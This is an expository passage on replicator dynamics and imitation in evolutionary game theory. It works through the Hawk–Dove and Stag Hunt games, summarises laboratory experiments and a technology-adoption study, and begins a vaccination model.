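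Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, separated the two explanations by hiding the payoffs from some players. In their experiment, 144 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma on the same kind of grid for 50 rounds. 80 of them saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and 64 saw only the choices. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% in both conditions, but individual decisions differed. When a neighbour was 10 points further ahead, the odds of switching rose by about 90% among those who could see earnings and by about 30% among those who could not.

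This is better evidence for payoff-based copying than the earlier matches, because the two conditions differed only in what people could see. But Grujić and Lenaerts point out that seeing a richer neighbour may provoke an emotional reaction instead of a decision to copy. This distinction matters little for the equation as long as people end up with the richer neighbour's option more often when the payoff gap is larger. The high rate of exploration matters more, because it adds a term that is not zero when p is 0 or 1.

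### Whether one person's payoff is a guide for another

Copying makes sense only if what worked for one person will also work for the person who copies it. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* points out that this may not hold when players face different partners, because one player's best strategy may be a poor one for another. Similarly, a worker who copies a colleague may lack the skill that the colleague's choice requires.

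Suppose half of a population earns 10 with the first option and 8 with the second, while the other half earns 4 with the first and 6 with the second. The richer half should use the first option and the poorer half the second. But a member of the poorer half who earns 6 with the second option, and sees someone earn 10 with the first, seems to have good reason to copy that person, and would then earn only 4. The problem is worse if payoffs are measured in utility, because its zero and unit are arbitrary for each person, so one person's utility of 10 can't be compared with another's utility of 6.

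Part of the answer is that people copy based on what they can see, such as money or travel time, so the payoff advantage in the equation has to be measured in the same terms. Schlag's results provide another answer, because copying in proportion to one's own shortfall also leads to the replicator equation and requires no knowledge of anyone else's payoff. This rule removes the comparison but not the original difficulty. In the example, someone who earns 6 when the possible payoffs run from 4 to 10 is dissatisfied two thirds of the time and then adopts the choice of a random peer, who is equally likely to come from either half of the population.

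A better reply is to restrict who copies whom. In Schlag's model of a game with two roles, people observe only others in their own role, and each role follows its own replicator equation. *A stochastic behavioral model and a `microscopic' foundation of evolutionary game theory* gives each pair of groups its own frequency of imitative meetings, which can be zero for groups with different payoffs. This works to the extent that people can tell who is in their position, as travellers to the same destination can. It fails for two patients with the same symptoms and different illnesses, because they cannot tell that their positions differ.

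Models in which people learn without reference to their peers usually lead to a different equation. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* replaces copying with introspection, in which players compare their payoff with what an alternative would have brought them. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* studies people who switch when their own payoff falls short of a personal target, whatever others earn. Neither process contains the factor p(1−p), because a person can take up an option that nobody uses. Cross's rule keeps the factor without comparing people, but every learner has to try both options personally.

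## Hawk–Dove: one population and two

In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals want the same food or territory, and each either fights for it or only threatens. Maynard Smith and Price simulated such contests in 1973 with five strategies. These included Hawk, which fights until it is seriously injured or its opponent retreats, and Mouse, which never fights and flees from any opponent that does. Maynard Smith later reduced the contest to these two strategies and changed Mouse's name to Dove.

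Let the prize be worth 4 and let an injury cost 6. When two Hawks fight, each is as likely to win the prize as to suffer the injury, so each can expect (4−6)/2 = −1. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize, and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves get 2 each. With p the share of Hawks, a Hawk's expected utility is −p + 4(1−p) = 4 − 5p and a Dove's is 2(1−p), so Hawk's payoff advantage is

Δu(p) = (4 − 5p) − (2 − 2p) = 2 − 3p

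This is positive below p = 2/3 and negative above it, so the only stable state is p = 2/3, where the two options coexist as in the snowdrift game. For any prize v and any larger injury cost c, the advantage is (v − cp)/2 and the share of Hawks settles at v/c. At p = 2/3, everybody earns 2/3 on average, a third of what each would earn in a population of only Doves.

### Why the mixture lasts

At p = 2/3, Hawk and Dove have equal payoffs, so nobody gains or loses by switching. The mixture lasts because whichever option becomes too common has the lower payoff. Hawk's advantage is −0.1 at 70% Hawks and +0.2 at 60%. By the slope test, small deviations shrink at a rate of 2/9 × 3 = 2/3 per unit of time.

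*State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) treats the same response as a weakness. Under its stricter standard, a state must remain a best response when the shares change slightly. The Hawk–Dove mixture fails because Dove is strictly better as soon as there are slightly too many Hawks. This matters when predicting a single round without knowing the exact shares. In a population that keeps adjusting, the same change in payoffs brings the share back to the mixture. The paper notes that its result does not contradict evolutionary stability.

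In a small population, people at the mixed state are not indifferent between Hawk and Dove, because nobody plays against themselves. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, work this out for 12 players. If 8 of them are Hawks, each Hawk faces 7 Hawks among 11 opponents, or 64%, and each Dove faces 8, or 73%. Hawk is the better choice below 2/3 and Dove above it, so anyone who switched alone would do worse.

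The equation determines the overall share of Hawk play but not the mix of types that produces it. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) adds a third type to the pure Hawks and pure Doves, one that plays Hawk with probability v/c in every contest. When two thirds of all actions are Hawk, the three types get the same payoff. A population of only the third type is therefore stationary, and so is one with two thirds pure Hawks and one third pure Doves.

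### Two groups that meet only each other

Now divide the population into two groups of equal size, and let the members of each meet only members of the other. Buyers and sellers of houses are in this position, with Hawk standing for insistence on a better price. If p and q are the two groups' shares of Hawks, a member of the first group meets a Hawk with probability q, and the replicator equations are

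dp/dt = p(1−p)(2 − 3q)

dq/dt = q(1−q)(2 − 3p)

At p = q = 2/3 both payoff advantages are zero, so this state is still a Nash equilibrium. To test its stability, let x = p − 2/3 and y = q − 2/3 be small deviations. Both p(1−p) and q(1−q) are close to 2/9, which gives

dx/dt ≈ −(2/3)y and dy/dt ≈ −(2/3)x

Adding and subtracting these two equations separates the motion into two parts:

d(x+y)/dt ≈ −(2/3)(x+y) and d(x−y)/dt ≈ +(2/3)(x−y)

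If the share of Hawks is above 2/3 by the same amount in both groups, both shares fall back to 2/3. But a difference between the two shares doubles about once per unit of time. Because the mixed state attracts in one direction and repels in the other, it is a saddle point and therefore unstable.

In a single population, surplus Hawks meet each other and lower their own payoff. When two groups play only against each other, surplus Hawks in the first group lower only the second group's payoff from Hawk. Members of the second group then turn to Dove, which raises the payoff from Hawk in the first. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, cite a general result that when groups play only against each other, no mixed state attracts all nearby states under the replicator equation. The same instability can occur with many groups, such as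 riders to different destinations.

The log-odds of Hawk change at the rate 2 − 3q in the first group and 2 − 3p in the second, so the gap between them changes at the rate 3(p − q). The group that starts with more Hawks therefore always has more. Suppose this is the first group. If both shares start below 2/3, both rise and the first group's share passes 2/3 first. If both start above 2/3, both fall and the second group's share drops below 2/3 first. Once p is above 2/3 and q is below it, Hawk does better in the first group and Dove in the second, so the first group approaches all Hawks and the second all Doves. The groups approach the mixed state only if they start with exactly equal shares, because p and q then follow the equation for one population.

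These equations also describe two individuals who learn by playing each other repeatedly, as in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011), where p and q are their probabilities of playing Hawk. Unless p and q start out equal, one player learns to play Hawk and the other Dove.

Once the groups have separated, every Hawk earns 4 and every Dove earns 0. A Dove that fought back would expect −1, so it is better off giving way. The average payoff across both groups is 2, three times that of the mixed state, but the Hawks receive the entire payoff.

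### The same people under two matching schemes

Early laboratory evidence for this separation was weak. In Daniel Friedman's experiments, published in 1996, players chose simultaneously in each of 10 to 16 rounds. With two groups, play stayed within two players of the mixed state in 81% of cases and came within one player of full separation in only 14%. Oprea and colleagues suspected that so few rounds were not enough to test a prediction about the long run.

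They therefore let people play in continuous time. Their 94 students took part in eight sessions, seven with 12 people and one with 10. Two Hawks earned 0 points each, two Doves earned 9 each, and a Hawk who met a Dove earned 15 while the Dove earned 3. These are the earlier payoffs multiplied by three, with 3 points added to each, so the predicted mixture is still two thirds Hawks. Each session had 20 periods of 120 seconds. The computer chose everyone's starting action at random, and people could then switch as often as they liked. Their earnings at each moment were an average over all their opponents.

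In ten of the periods, everyone played against everyone else. In the other ten, the same people played only against the opposite half of the session. Half of the sessions began with each scheme. The instructions described both schemes but did not identify which was in force. The options were neutrally labelled A and B. The table compares the predictions with Oprea and colleagues' estimates for the end of a period.

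| | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two groups, predicted | Two groups, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Hawks | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap between the two halves | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Earnings, as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

The predicted gap of 21 percentage points in one population comes from chance alone, since two sets of six people rarely contain equally many Hawks. With two groups, the gap was still growing when the period ended. At that point, on average, about one person in the Hawk group was playing Dove, and between one and two in the Dove group were playing Hawk. The same people faced the same payoffs throughout, so the difference between the one-population and two-group results must come from who played whom.

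The start of the two-group periods fits the equations less well. Hawk play jumped to two thirds or more before it declined. The equations predict some increase from a start near one half, because Hawk earns more than Dove in both groups until the share of Hawk in one of them passes 2/3. But the jump was sharpest in the later periods, when people could have returned to the roles they already knew. Oprea and colleagues suspect short vendettas, in which both groups held out for the larger prize.

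Individual players' choices differed from the population's mix. According to the study's *Online Appendices* (2023), about half of the players were specialists, who spent at least 80% of a period on one option, more often Hawk. Others switched frequently, and in an average second about 10% of players changed their choice. In one population, only about 60% of players were using the better option at any moment. They had little to gain by using it more often, since the two options paid almost the same after the first few seconds.

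The random starts also allowed a test of which group becomes the Hawks. The replicator equations predict that it is always the group that starts with more Hawks. Other rules under which the better option gains ground guarantee this only when one group starts above 2/3 Hawks and the other below. Starts of this kind did affect the outcome. The previous period's Hawk group kept its role in 17 of 19 cases when it was the group above 2/3, and in 9 of 20 when its opponents were. When both groups started on the same side of 2/3, it kept its role in 6 of 8 cases when it started with more Hawks than its opponents and in 10 of 11 when it did not. These numbers are small, but they don't support the replicator equations' more specific prediction, and they suggest that people carried their roles over from one period to the next.

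### Encounters within and between groups

Many conflicts involve both kinds of encounter. Village traders, for example, bargain with their neighbours as well as with visitors, and may use the same approach for both. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, give encounters between groups a weight κ and those within a group a weight 1−κ. With the payoffs used above, the first group's equation becomes

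dp/dt = p(1−p)(2 − 3[(1−κ)p + κq])

and the second group's is the same with p and q exchanged. Near p = q = 2/3 the deviations now follow

dx/dt ≈ −(2/3)[(1−κ)x + κy] and dy/dt ≈ −(2/3)[(1−κ)y + κx]

Their sum shrinks at the rate 2/3 for every κ. For the difference, subtraction gives

d(x−y)/dt ≈ −(2/3)(1−2κ)(x−y)

A gap between the two groups therefore shrinks if κ is below 1/2 and grows if κ is above 1/2. Surplus Hawks in one group lower the payoff from Hawk in both groups, but when κ is above 1/2 they lower it less in their own group than in the other. This threshold does not depend on the size of the prize or the injury cost.

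Above κ = 1/2 the groups do not immediately separate completely. Suppose the first group is all Hawks. Setting the second group's advantage to zero gives

q = (2 − 3κ)/(3(1−κ))

which is 1/3 at κ = 1/2, 1/6 at κ = 0.6, and 0 at κ = 2/3. So below 1/2 both groups settle at two thirds Hawks, between 1/2 and 2/3 one group is all Hawks while the other mixes, and above 2/3 one group is all Hawks and the other all Doves. The intermediate region occurs neither with one population nor with two groups that meet only each other. In general it ends at v/c or 1 − v/c, whichever is larger, and it disappears when the injury costs exactly twice the prize. If the injury costs more than that, the group that does not mix is all Doves.

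In Düsseldorf, 144 people played with the same point payoffs as in the earlier study, in six sessions, each with two groups of 12. Each session went through six values of κ in varying order, for 210 seconds each, and the groups were redrawn for each value. The table shows the gap between the two groups' shares of Hawks during the last minute at each value.

| Weight κ of encounters between groups | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
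|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 points | 0 to 13 points |
| 0.6 | 83 points | 13 to 65 points, average 29 |
| 0.8 | 100 points | 45 to 95 points |
| 1 | 100 points | average 93 points |

The gap did not differ significantly among the three lowest values of κ. It grew when κ rose from 0.4 to 0.6 and again from 0.6 to 0.8, and the reported significance levels imply that both increases occurred in every session. But at κ = 0.6, only three sessions showed anything like the predicted combination of a Hawk group and a mixed group. The other three looked much as they had at lower values of κ. Hawks also made up less than two thirds of the mixed populations.

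When only encounters between groups counted, at least 96% of the Hawk group played Hawk in every session, but the Dove group always contained some Hawks. Benndorf and colleagues think that some members of the Dove group deliberately gave up points, hoping to push play towards the equilibrium that favoured their group. At κ = 0.8, the two groups switched roles several times in some sessions.

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) later extended their approach from Hawk–Dove to all symmetric games with two options and found ten regions with different sets of stable states. They also ran continuous-time experiments with 48 variants. Play largely confirmed the predictions, but it settled further from a predicted state when the eigenvalues there were smaller, which means that small deviations shrink more slowly under the replicator equation. At full separation in Hawk–Dove, the rates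 at which deviations shrink equal the points a player would lose by switching alone, which are 6 for a Hawk and 3 for a Dove. The lower rate for Doves may be another reason why the Dove groups strayed further from the prediction in both earlier experiments.

### Noisy responses

Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017) explain the deviations in the Düsseldorf data by noise in people's responses to payoffs. In the version that Martínez Martínez (2016), in *Three essays on equilibrium selection with coupled populations*, sets out, a person who reconsiders copies nobody and chooses Hawk with a probability that follows the curve of the Fermi rule, with Δu in place of the difference between two people's payoffs. For one population this gives

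dp/dt = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔu)) − p

At p = 2/3 both options have the same payoff, so only half of those who reconsider choose Hawk, and the Hawk share falls. It settles between 1/2 and 2/3. Noise also means that the groups start to diverge only at some κ above 1/2, because a small gap between them creates only a small payoff advantage, to which people respond weakly.

Both effects appear in the data. For values of κ below 1/2, the share of Hawks averaged 58%, and all six session averages lay between 55% and 60%. At κ = 0.6, the average gap was 29 points instead of 83. Independent evidence of noise also comes from an experiment by Daniel Stephenson, described by Arigapudi and colleagues, in which 10 to 20% of subjects switched from a better option to a worse one even though they could see the exact payoffs.

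The sizes of the two effects are harder to reconcile. Martínez Martínez's best single fit to all the data is β = 2.51 per point. At this value the model predicts that separation begins at about κ = 0.6, consistent with the weak separation observed there, but it also predicts 64% Hawks in the mixed state, only about a third of the way from 67% to the observed 58%. A β of about 0.45 would produce 58%, but with that much noise the groups would not separate even at κ = 1, where the actual gap was 93 points. Noise also does not explain why Oprea and colleagues' Santa Cruz students played Hawk slightly more often than predicted in one population. Something else probably kept the Düsseldorf players from choosing Hawk more often. Risk aversion is one candidate, since Hawk's payoffs range from 0 to 15 and Dove's only from 3 to 9.

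### Direction and speed

The experiments mainly test which state a population reaches, and many adjustment rules predict the same one. Arigapudi and colleagues point out that, from almost any starting point, one group comes to play Hawk and the other Dove under every rule that increases the share of the better option. Best-response adjustment therefore passes this test as well as the replicator equation does.

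Rules based on less information can lead to a different outcome. Arigapudi and colleagues consider newcomers who look at a few random opponents and choose the best reply to what they see. Suppose the prize is worth 90% of the injury cost, so that Hawk is the better choice unless more than 90% of opponents are Hawks. Suppose also that half of the newcomers look at one opponent and half at five, and that the groups start close to full separation. A newcomer to the Dove group who sees even one Dove chooses Hawk, so if 1% of the Hawk group are stray Doves, about 3% of the Dove group's newcomers choose Hawk. A newcomer to the Hawk group chooses Dove only after looking at a single opponent and seeing a Hawk, so 3% stray Hawks in the Dove group lead 1.5% of these newcomers to choose Dove. This is more than the initial 1%, so the strays multiply and the separation breaks down.

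In both Hawk–Dove experiments, participants saw the exact payoff of each option, which favours separation. Arigapudi and colleagues propose a version in which people see only their own opponent's action. They expect both groups to remain mixed in this version when the prize is close to the injury cost.

These data hardly test the slowdown near unanimity that the factor p(1−p) implies and best-response adjustment lacks. Oprea and colleagues acknowledge that they have almost no data from moments when both groups were nearly all Hawks or nearly all Doves. With random starts, most periods began near one half, where the factor barely varies. Even with only one Hawk in a group of six, p(1−p) is still more than half its maximum.

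A large population that starts with very few Hawks would distinguish the replicator equation from best-response adjustment more clearly. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 6, the replicator equation predicts that a single population takes 3.3 time units to go from 1% to 50% Hawks, and 5.6 if it starts at 0.01%. Under best-response adjustment, starting at 0.01% would take almost no longer than starting at 1%.

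In *A comparison of learning and replicator dynamics using experimental data* (1998), Cheung and Friedman compared the replicator equation with belief learning, in which players use past rounds to estimate what their opponents will do and lean towards the better reply. The data came from 18 sessions with 8 to 16 paid players each, who completed more than 100 runs of at least ten rounds in games with two options. Belief learning fitted slightly better when there was one population and much better when there were two, even though Cheung and Friedman had removed its allowances for differences between individuals and treatments to give both models the same number of free parameters.

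## Stag Hunt: an option that pays more as it spreads

In the Stag Hunt, an option gains an advantage as it spreads, unlike in Hawk–Dove, where it loses one. The game comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about men hunting a deer, who succeed only if each stays at his post, though any of them would leave it to chase a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, Skyrms (2004) gives hunting hare a payoff of 3 whatever anyone else does, and hunting stag a payoff of 4 if the partner joins in and 0 if not.

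Let p be the share of stag hunters in a large population that meets in random pairs. A stag hunter's expected utility is 4p, so the payoff advantage of stag and the replicator equation are

Δu(p) = 4p − 3 and dp/dt = p(1−p)(4p − 3)

The advantage is negative below p = 3/4 and positive above it. All three stationary states, 0, 3/4 and 1, are Nash equilibria, but the middle one is unstable because Δu slopes upwards there. It separates two basins of attraction: populations with less than 75% stag hunters end up hunting only hare, and those with more end up hunting only stag. Hare's basin is therefore three times the size of stag's.

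### Two paths from near the threshold

Suppose one population starts with 70% stag hunters and another with 80%. In both, the better option leads by only 0.2. The time it takes to get from one share to another is the difference between the values of this function at the two shares:

T(p) = (4/3)ln|4p − 3| − ln(1−p) − (1/3)ln p

Its derivative is 1 divided by the right side of the replicator equation. Stag's share of the first population falls to 50% after 1.7 time units, to 10% after 3.0 and to 1% after 3.8. Its share of the second rises to 90% after 2.1 and to 99% after 5.0. Stag takes longer to take over than hare does because its payoff lead never exceeds 1, while hare's approaches 3 as stag hunters disappear.

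Very close to the threshold, the two options have almost equal payoffs, so the population changes slowly at first. Small deviations from the threshold grow at a rate of 3/16 × 4 = 0.75, so they double about every 0.9 time units. A population that starts at 76% takes 7.3 time units to reach 99%.

The average payoff is 4p² + 3(1−p), which is 2.86 at the start of the first path. It falls to 2.44 when three eighths of the population still hunt stag, then rises to 3. As it falls, many stag hunters get nothing because their partners have already stopped hunting stag.

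### Switching alone and switching together

When everybody hunts hare, a person who switches to stag alone lowers their payoff from 3 to 0. The state is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that nobody can gain by switching alone.

Suppose a fraction s of the population switches from hare to stag at once. Each of them meets another stag hunter with probability s and so earns 4s on average. If 60% switch, they earn 2.4 each, which is less than the 3 they earned from hare. If 80% switch, they earn 3.2 each, which is more. So nobody gains by switching alone, but people who switch together gain if they make up more than three quarters of the population. When everybody hunts stag, no group gains by switching back to hare, because its members get 3 instead of 4 however many of them switch.

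The figure of three quarters depends on random matching. If the people who switched could choose to hunt with each other, two would be enough.

Stag hunting is harder to establish when it takes a larger party. David Hume, whom Skyrms quotes, observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. If a hunt needs all n members of the party, stag pays 4pⁿ⁻¹ on average, where p is the share of the population that hunts stag. The threshold is the value of p at which this equals 3, the payoff from hunting hare. It is 75% for two hunters, 96.9% for ten and 99.97% for a thousand.

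Taylor and Jonker discussed joint action in 1978, using a game with three options. In that game, an invading mixture of two types could exploit its higher average payoff only if the type that earned more gave part of its gains to the other, to keep the mixture constant. They concluded that a state without evolutionary stability is always vulnerable to "some concerted action on the part of a deviant subgroup", and that analysing such action would need a new kind of game theory. Their subgroup can be tiny but has to share its gains, whereas the group in the Stag Hunt has to be very large but doesn't need to share, because every member gains.

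The replicator equation doesn't include people anticipating what others will do or agreeing to switch together. It sets the rate of change from the payoffs at the current share. With 1% stag hunters, these are 0.04 for stag and 3 for hare, and what stag would pay if 80% joined has no effect. In the version based on copying, people reconsider one at a time and look at what somebody else is earning now. An agreement can enter only from outside, as a new starting point. If 80% of a hare-hunting population agree to change, p jumps from 0 to 0.8 and the equation describes what follows. Skyrms concludes that a population can't get from hunting hare to hunting stag under the replicator equation. The same is true of any deterministic rule under which options that do better than average gain users and those that do worse lose them.

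### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Everyone prefers the state in which all hunt stag, since each hunter then gets 4 instead of 3. Game theorists call it the payoff-dominant equilibrium. But hare is the better choice for someone who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt either, because stag then yields 2 on average and hare 3. This makes the state in which all hunt hare the risk-dominant equilibrium. Both terms come from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who argued in 1988 that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In 1995 Harsanyi abandoned this view in favour of risk dominance.

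With two options, the risk-dominant one has the larger basin of attraction. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare has the same expected payoffs as in a population with p = 1/2. If hare is better there, p = 1/2 lies in hare's basin, so that basin covers more than half of all starting points. If hare pays h, stag's threshold is h/4, and stag is risk-dominant when h is below 2. In Miękisz's version, a shared stag is worth 5 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, so the threshold is 60% and hare is still risk-dominant.

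The size of the basins also matters when people occasionally choose at random. In a population of 100 with Skyrms's payoffs, about 25 people must switch at around the same time to end stag hunting, but about 75 must switch to establish it. If such random choices are rare and independent, the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare in the very long run. In a large population, however, the wait for enough people to switch to stag at once can be too long to matter in practice.

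### Three games with the same threshold

Multiplying Δu by a constant changes how fast a population moves under the replicator equation, but not where it ends up. In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) tested three games that differ in this constant. In all three, two stag hunters earned 45 each and a lone one earned nothing. Hare's payoffs varied so that the threshold was always 80%, while the payoff advantage at any other share differed by a factor of up to 3.3.

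Each game had 64 players, 192 in total, split into cohorts of eight. Each cohort played 75 rounds, with partners drawn at random within the cohort. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, reanalysed the data together with data from seven other experiments. The table shows their figures for rounds 1 and 8. The figures for the third game also include 64 people from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.

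| Hare's payoff against stag, against hare | Payoff advantage of stag | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 40 | 50(p − 0.8) | 53% | 31% |
| 40, 20 | 25(p − 0.8) | 70% | 55% |
| 42, 12 | 15(p − 0.8) | 75% | 71% |

In all three games the average started below the threshold and fell, and it fell furthest where the advantage was largest. Battalio and colleagues also found that larger payoff differences made people more likely to choose the better option and more responsive to what had happened in earlier rounds. These findings agree with the claim that the size of the advantage affects speed.

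The relative speeds fit the equation less well. If the second game had moved at half the speed of the first, as the equation requires, its average would have dropped only to about 67% by round 8, because it started closer to the threshold, but it dropped to 55%. The comparison is rough, since each average combines eight small cohorts with different starts. In round 8, one cohort in the second game had one stag hunter left out of eight, and another had seven.

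The sizes of the payoffs also affected players' first choices, before they had anything to respond to. In the second game 70% began with stag, compared with only 53% in the first. The equation cannot explain this difference because it takes the starting share as given, but that share can determine which basin a cohort is in. In a cohort of eight with seven stag hunters, six of each stag hunter's seven opponents (86%) also hunt stag, so each does best to continue. With six stag hunters the figure is 71%, and each would do better with hare. By round 8, at least one cohort in the second game had enough stag hunters to make stag the better choice, and none in the first game did. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the equation's claim about speed, but the payoffs also influenced the outcome through the starting share.

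Even the claim about stationary states fails when responses are noisy, as in the model that Martínez Martínez fitted to the Hawk–Dove data. A stable state with mostly stag hunters then exists only if β times the slope of Δu exceeds about 19.6. At β = 1 per point, the games with slopes 50 and 25 have such a state, but the game with slope 15 does not.

### Where groups start and where they finish

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data from all eight experiments, covering 970 people and 18 combinations of payoffs. Hare was risk-dominant in 14 of these combinations. By the eighth round, some sessions with a risk-dominant hare had reached 100% stag, and others had reached zero. Stag can therefore win without being risk-dominant, but it did become more common as its basin grew. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) offers one reason people may hunt stag when its basin is below one half.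 In its model, people weigh the costs and benefits of each further step of reasoning, and hunting stag can be rational.

In an experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, 70 students played 16 different stag hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. The games' thresholds ranged from 24% to 91%. The share choosing stag should rise if it starts above a game's threshold and fall if it starts below. Between the first and last rounds, it moved in the predicted direction in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, it started above the threshold but fell. One of these started only a percentage point above. In another, with a threshold of 43%, the share averaged 57% at the end, but one session finished above 90% and another below 20%.

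Like the Hawk–Dove experiments, this test does not single out the replicator equation. The results also depend on what other games people are playing. In a game with a threshold of 62%, stag fell from 47% to 20% among students who played it alongside 15 other games. Among students who played only this game, stag started above 47% and rose to high levels. Dal Bó and colleagues made the single game more complicated by adding options, but this did not reproduce the difference.

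### Crossing a threshold in the laboratory

A population that starts near zero cannot cross even a low threshold under the replicator equation. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) found that people can cross one, using 54 artificial societies of 20 people each. At first everybody preferred the same option. Over time preferences shifted until nearly everyone wanted to switch to the other, but anyone who chose differently from the majority paid a penalty.

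VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* reports that when switching became worthwhile only after 43% had switched, the share who switched never exceeded 20% in any of six societies. With thresholds of 30% and 23%, 11 of 12 societies changed. The researchers' model, which assumes that people differ in their expectations and in how much risk they accept, had predicted a dividing line of about 35%. It correctly predicted whether a society would change in 96% of cases.

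The societies that changed had a group of leaders who kept choosing the new option while it was still costing them money. Someone who responds only to current payoffs would have returned to the old one. Two other treatments kept the same payoffs and 43% threshold. In one, people received precise information about others' preferences, and in the other they could express their preference in a poll. Ten of the 12 societies in these treatments changed. The poll gave people a reason to expect that others would move as well, which comes close to a joint switch, something the equation does not allow for.

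Temporary payments can have the same effect. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, put people in firms of four, where the lowest effort determined everybody's bonus. This is a stag hunt with five options instead of two, but the two lowest efforts are enough to show the problem. An employee who made no effort earned 200 points. One who put in ten hours earned 150 if anyone else made no effort and, at the initial bonus rate, 210 if the other three also put in ten hours. Ten hours was therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all three would do the same was at least 5/6, which requires about 94% for each of them if they choose independently. Most firms fell to zero effort within ten rounds.

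A higher bonus raised the payoff of 210 to 290, which lowered the required probability to about 71% per colleague. Effort rose, and it stayed higher in firms where the bonus later returned to its old level. A much smaller increase in the bonus worked just as well, even though it lowered the required probability only to about 85%. Stopping and restarting the game without changing the bonus had no effect.

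These firms all started far below the thresholds, so lowering the threshold cannot explain the recovery. Brandts and Cooper think the increase worked as a signal. Nearly everyone raised their effort when it was announced, and those who had hesitated followed. Coordinating this way is easier for four people who stay together and see each other's choices than for a large population of strangers.

### Network effects and temporary subsidies

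A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as with telephones or payment apps. Its payoff advantage then rises with the adoption share. If the product is worthless without other users but better than the alternative once everybody has it, the population is in a stag hunt.

Suppose the government pays every stag hunter a subsidy σ, so that

Δu(p) = 4p − 3 + σ

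The share starts to rise only if the subsidy σ exceeds 3 − 4p, which is 2.96 at 1% adoption and 1 at 50%. At zero adoption no subsidy works, because there is nobody to copy. With a subsidy of 3.5, the advantage becomes 4p + 0.5, which is positive at every share, and adoption climbs from 1% to the old threshold of 75% in 5.6 time units. Above that threshold, stag is the better choice even without the subsidy, so adoption keeps rising after the subsidy ends.

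If the subsidy ends after 5.0 units, adoption has reached only 36% and falls back to zero. The last tenth of the programme decides the outcome because adoption is rising fastest then. A population that starts at 50% needs much less, since a subsidy of 1.5 takes it to 75% in 1.2 units. The effect is permanent because the game has two stable states. In a game with only one, such as the snowdrift game, the population returns to its previous level after the payments stop.

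India's cash shortage of 2016 was an unplanned trial of this mechanism. On 8 November the government declared the two largest banknotes, which made up 86.4% of the currency in circulation by value, void overnight. Replacements were scarce until early 2017. In *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023) studied how this affected the use of an electronic wallet, an app through which shops accept payments from customers' phones. Joining cost a shop almost nothing. In their model, a shop's profit from using the wallet rises in a straight line with the share of other shops that use it, as with stag, while its profit from cash depends on how much cash is available. The shortage therefore worked like a subsidy to the wallet, although it worked by making cash less profitable and did considerable economic damage.

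The number of shops using the wallet rose sharply and did not fall back when cash returned. More new shops also kept joining afterwards in districts where the shortage had been more severe. The response was stronger and lasted longer in districts near cities where many shops already had the wallet, just as a population at 50% needs less of a push than one at 1%. Crouzet and colleagues estimate that adoption would have been about 45% lower without network effects. They calculate that a shortage half as severe at the start but twice as persistent would have raised long-run adoption by about 20% and reduced the differences between regions.

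Their shops reconsider at random moments and choose whichever option they expect to be more profitable in the future, rather than following the replicator equation. The factor p(1−p) is therefore absent, and expectations about other shops matter. A temporary push can have a lasting effect for the same reason in both models, but the times calculated above would differ.

A lasting rise does not by itself prove that a threshold was crossed. Agarwal and Ritadhi (2023), in *Cash Is King*, found that debit card payments rose 12% during the same shortage in the areas it hit hardest, and that the increase persisted. They attribute it more to learning by doing than to social networks. Someone who has learned to pay by card may keep doing so whatever others do, because the experience has permanently raised their own payoff. Each explanation may be right for a different product. According to Crouzet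 and colleagues, card payments rose because people who already had cards used them more, whereas the wallet kept attracting new shops after the shortage ended, which learning by existing users does not explain.

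## Vaccination: a payoff that follows the epidemic

In the Stag Hunt and Hawk–Dove, the payoffs depend only on how many people currently choose each option. But the value of a vaccine depends on how much infection is around, which depends on how many parents vaccinated their children in earlier years. In 2005, the applied mathematician Chris Bauch combined the replicator equation with a standard epidemic model to study this feedback.

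### Bauch's model

Parents decide whether to vaccinate a newborn against a disease such as measles, and the vaccine gives lifelong immunity. Let p be the share of parents who currently choose to vaccinate (Bauch writes x), and let I be the fraction of the population that is infected. A parent who vaccinates accepts the vaccine's perceived risk, r_v. A parent who declines accepts a risk of r_i × m × I, where r_i is the perceived harm of an infection and m converts current infection into a perceived chance of catching it. The payoff advantage of vaccinating is therefore r_i m I − r_v. Parents copy one another in proportion to this difference, which gives

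dp/dt = κp(1−p)(ωI − 1)

Here ω = m r_i/r_v weighs the perceived risk of infection against that of the vaccine, and κ is the speed of copying multiplied by r_v. The other two equations, as Chang, Piraveenan and Prokopenko (2019) restate them in *The effects of imitation dynamics on vaccination behaviours in SIR-network model*, describe the epidemic:

dS/dt = μ(1−p) − βSI − μS

dI/dt = βSI − γI − μI

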